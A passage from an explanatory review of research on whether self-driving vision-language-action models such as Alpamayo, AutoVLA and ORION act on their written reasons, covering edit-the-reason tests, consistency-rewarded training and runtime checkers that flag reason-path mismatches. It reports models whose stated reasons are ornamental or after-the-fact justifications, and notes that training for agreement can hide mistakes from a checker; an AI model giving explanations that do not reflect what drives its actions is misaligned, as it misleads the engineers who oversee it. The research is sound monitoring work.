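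Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changes of meaning. Nvidia gave the newer Alpamayo-1.5 extra reinforcement learning to improve the agreement between its stated reasons and its path, which may explain the difference. But *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

Losing the reason altogether affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes in its meaning did. An empty or meaningless reason is unlike anything in their training, so some disturbance is expected. Rewriting ORION's decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. This result contradicts *ORION* (2025), which claims, based on example scenes, that the path follows the stated reasoning.

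Other tests gave similar results for ORION. *VLADriveBench* edited the models' stated reasons in closed-loop simulation. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), it found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons shape its actions while ORION's do not. The simulated images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on text, so *VLADriveBench* treats the size of the effects it measured as an upper limit. When Chembu and colleagues described changes to a scene in words, such as a green light turning red, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of 1,000 cases.

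### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on the images. They erased the object named in each reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, so they weren't just stock phrases. But the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck gone, its stated plan was to nudge left because of another vehicle, yet the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

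A model's stated reason can depend on the images and still describe them wrongly. Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons by hand and judged 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 included something the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. They judged 61 of 75 reasons for keeping the lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes.

### Matching the words without depending on them

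AutoVLA's planned path went to the side given in its written decision in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, or 93%. Yet replacing that decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Both results can hold because the written decision and the path have common causes, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model writes that it will turn left and plans a left turn. Editing the written decision doesn't change the instruction, so the model still plans a left turn.

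Yu and colleagues cite a test by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it didn't. A severe disturbance could have changed both the reason and the path, so this doesn't establish that the reason moved the path.

Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side the model had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. But Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and they state no minimum distance for counting a path as left or right. This method works well enough for AutoVLA on DriveLM, where typical left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns. Small sideways nudges, which appear in several of the published Alpamayo examples, are poorly suited to it.

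On a curved road, a car's sideways movement from its original heading can differ from its movement within the lane, which makes a nudge hard to detect. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle curve with a radius of 500 metres, that puts it about 64²/(2 × 500) = 4.1 metres to one side of its original heading, which is more than most nudges. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right because the lane curved right, but the car moved 1.5 metres left relative to the lane.

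Bends in the road alone probably don't explain the near-chance result of 71 out of 155. If each nudge lasted until the end of the path, and bends were equally common in both directions, the typical left and right paths would still end twice the size of the nudge apart. The actual gap was 0.01 metres. However, a car that passed a bin and returned to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds would also leave no gap, so the result doesn't show whether the path is unrelated to the stated direction or follows it briefly. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a better test.

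Yu and colleagues' annotators did take the lane into account, and judged that the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the 100 cases where the reason was reliable. Many of those reasons only involved keeping the lane or following the car ahead, which are easier to match than a nudge.

### Why one test found no influence at all

Chembu and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason affects its path in a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the reason with five others: a pedestrian approaching, the light having turned red, accelerating, turning left, and turning right. The five paths stayed close together, even when the team hid the images, the car's past motion, or both. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "ornamental".

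Manalu and colleagues tested 349 driving events, with three random seeds for each. An average effect of 0.64 metres is compatible with no visible effect in one of those events, especially if a few scenes account for most of the average. Chembu and colleagues also judged the spread of the paths by eye, and a small shift is easy to miss on a plot that shows the whole path. They acknowledge that their conclusion applies to the scene they tested.

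The inputs differed too. Manalu and colleagues used Nvidia's own recordings, which have the format Alpamayo expects, while the single scene came from the nuScenes data set. It is harder to explain why the reason had no effect when the model had neither images nor past motion. The new text may never have properly reached the action expert, which would look the same as a path that doesn't depend on the text. Running both procedures on the same scenes would settle this.

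The two teams agree that removing Alpamayo-1.5's reason hardly changed its path in their tests. In some scenes, though, a wrong reason can send it off course.

### Training the reason and the path to agree

Foutter and colleagues first compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The training often made the path more accurate even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse. They concluded that better driving doesn't reliably lead to better reasons, and set out to reward the reasons directly.

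Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five pairs of items for consistency, such as the description with the image and the path with the justification. Pinocchio learned from labels from Google's Gemini and matched them with 87% balanced accuracy. The planner then trained on about 100,000 American driving scenes, with rewards for accurate paths and for outputs that Pinocchio rated consistent. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

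| Training after the initial imitation stage | Path error, relative to path-only training | All five pairs consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +47% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path only | 0 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasons that resemble an expert's | +2.7% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for the path and for consistency | +3.7% | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Consistency rose by 18 percentage points over path-only training, while the paths became slightly less accurate. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce output that Gemini scores highly. The scores also don't show that the path depends on the reason, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent reason can still be an after-the-fact justification. They tried a reward based on swapping reasons, which comes closer to testing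 dependence, but it left consistency almost unchanged at 43.9%.

The researchers expected faithful reasons to matter most in rare situations, so they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 German scenes. The planner trained for consistency gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the planner trained only on paths and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Its path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the path-only planner. Both differences from the path-only planner could be due to chance.

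So more consistent reasons came with slightly less accurate paths in ordinary scenes, and possibly more accurate ones in rare scenes. None of these tests was closed-loop, so they provide no evidence about crashes. A path that differs a little from the human driver's may be just as safe.

Rewarding a model for agreement between its stated reasons and its actions may also make it worse at identifying causes. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 37% of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes in driving scenes, while the model it descends from answered 71% correctly. Chembu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia's agreement reward discourages any reasoning that doesn't fit typical driving. This is a guess, because they compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models. The format of Alpamayo-1.5's answers may explain part of the drop, since it scored below the 46% expected from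 random answers and the test counts unreadable answers as wrong.

### Checking agreement while driving

Engineers can check each reason against its path without changing the model, and raise an alarm when the two don't match. Yu and colleagues tested this on the 100 reliable reasons, 26 of which had a path that didn't match. One version of the check used written rules. The others gave the reason and the path to a language or decision model, and some of these also gave it the path's position relative to the lane.

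| Checker | Mismatches detected, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without lane position | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane position | 21 | 7 | 3.8 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.1 s |

The best checker detected 81% of mismatches and raised a false alarm on 5% of matching pairs. Adding the lane position removed many false alarms on bends. Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second, and of the timed checkers that use a model, only Jev comes close to that speed. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Its false-alarm rate is 30%, so it would raise about three false alarms a second if every plan matched its stated reason.

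Engineers could wait for two alarms in a row. When another language model was the checker, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

A mismatch is a warning sign, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The best checker flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues chose these scenes for variety, and unsafe paths should be far rarer in ordinary driving. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. That is far too few to justify braking at every alarm, though the alarms could still help engineers choose which recordings to review.

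The check treats the model's stated reason and its path as two partly independent results from the same images, so the reason doesn't have to cause the path. If the path always followed the reason, the two would never disagree. Training a model to make them agree could therefore reduce mismatches without reducing the underlying mistakes.

Agreement is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. If a model fails to recognise a closed lane, it may write that the lane is clear and then drive between the cones, and the check will pass. The checker also can't determine whether the reason or the path is at fault when they disagree, and Yu and colleagues relied on people to remove the unreliable reasons first. But if the reason correctly mentions the closure and the path enters the lane anyway, the model probably recognised the closure, so engineers should start by looking for the fault in how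 it turned that information into a path.
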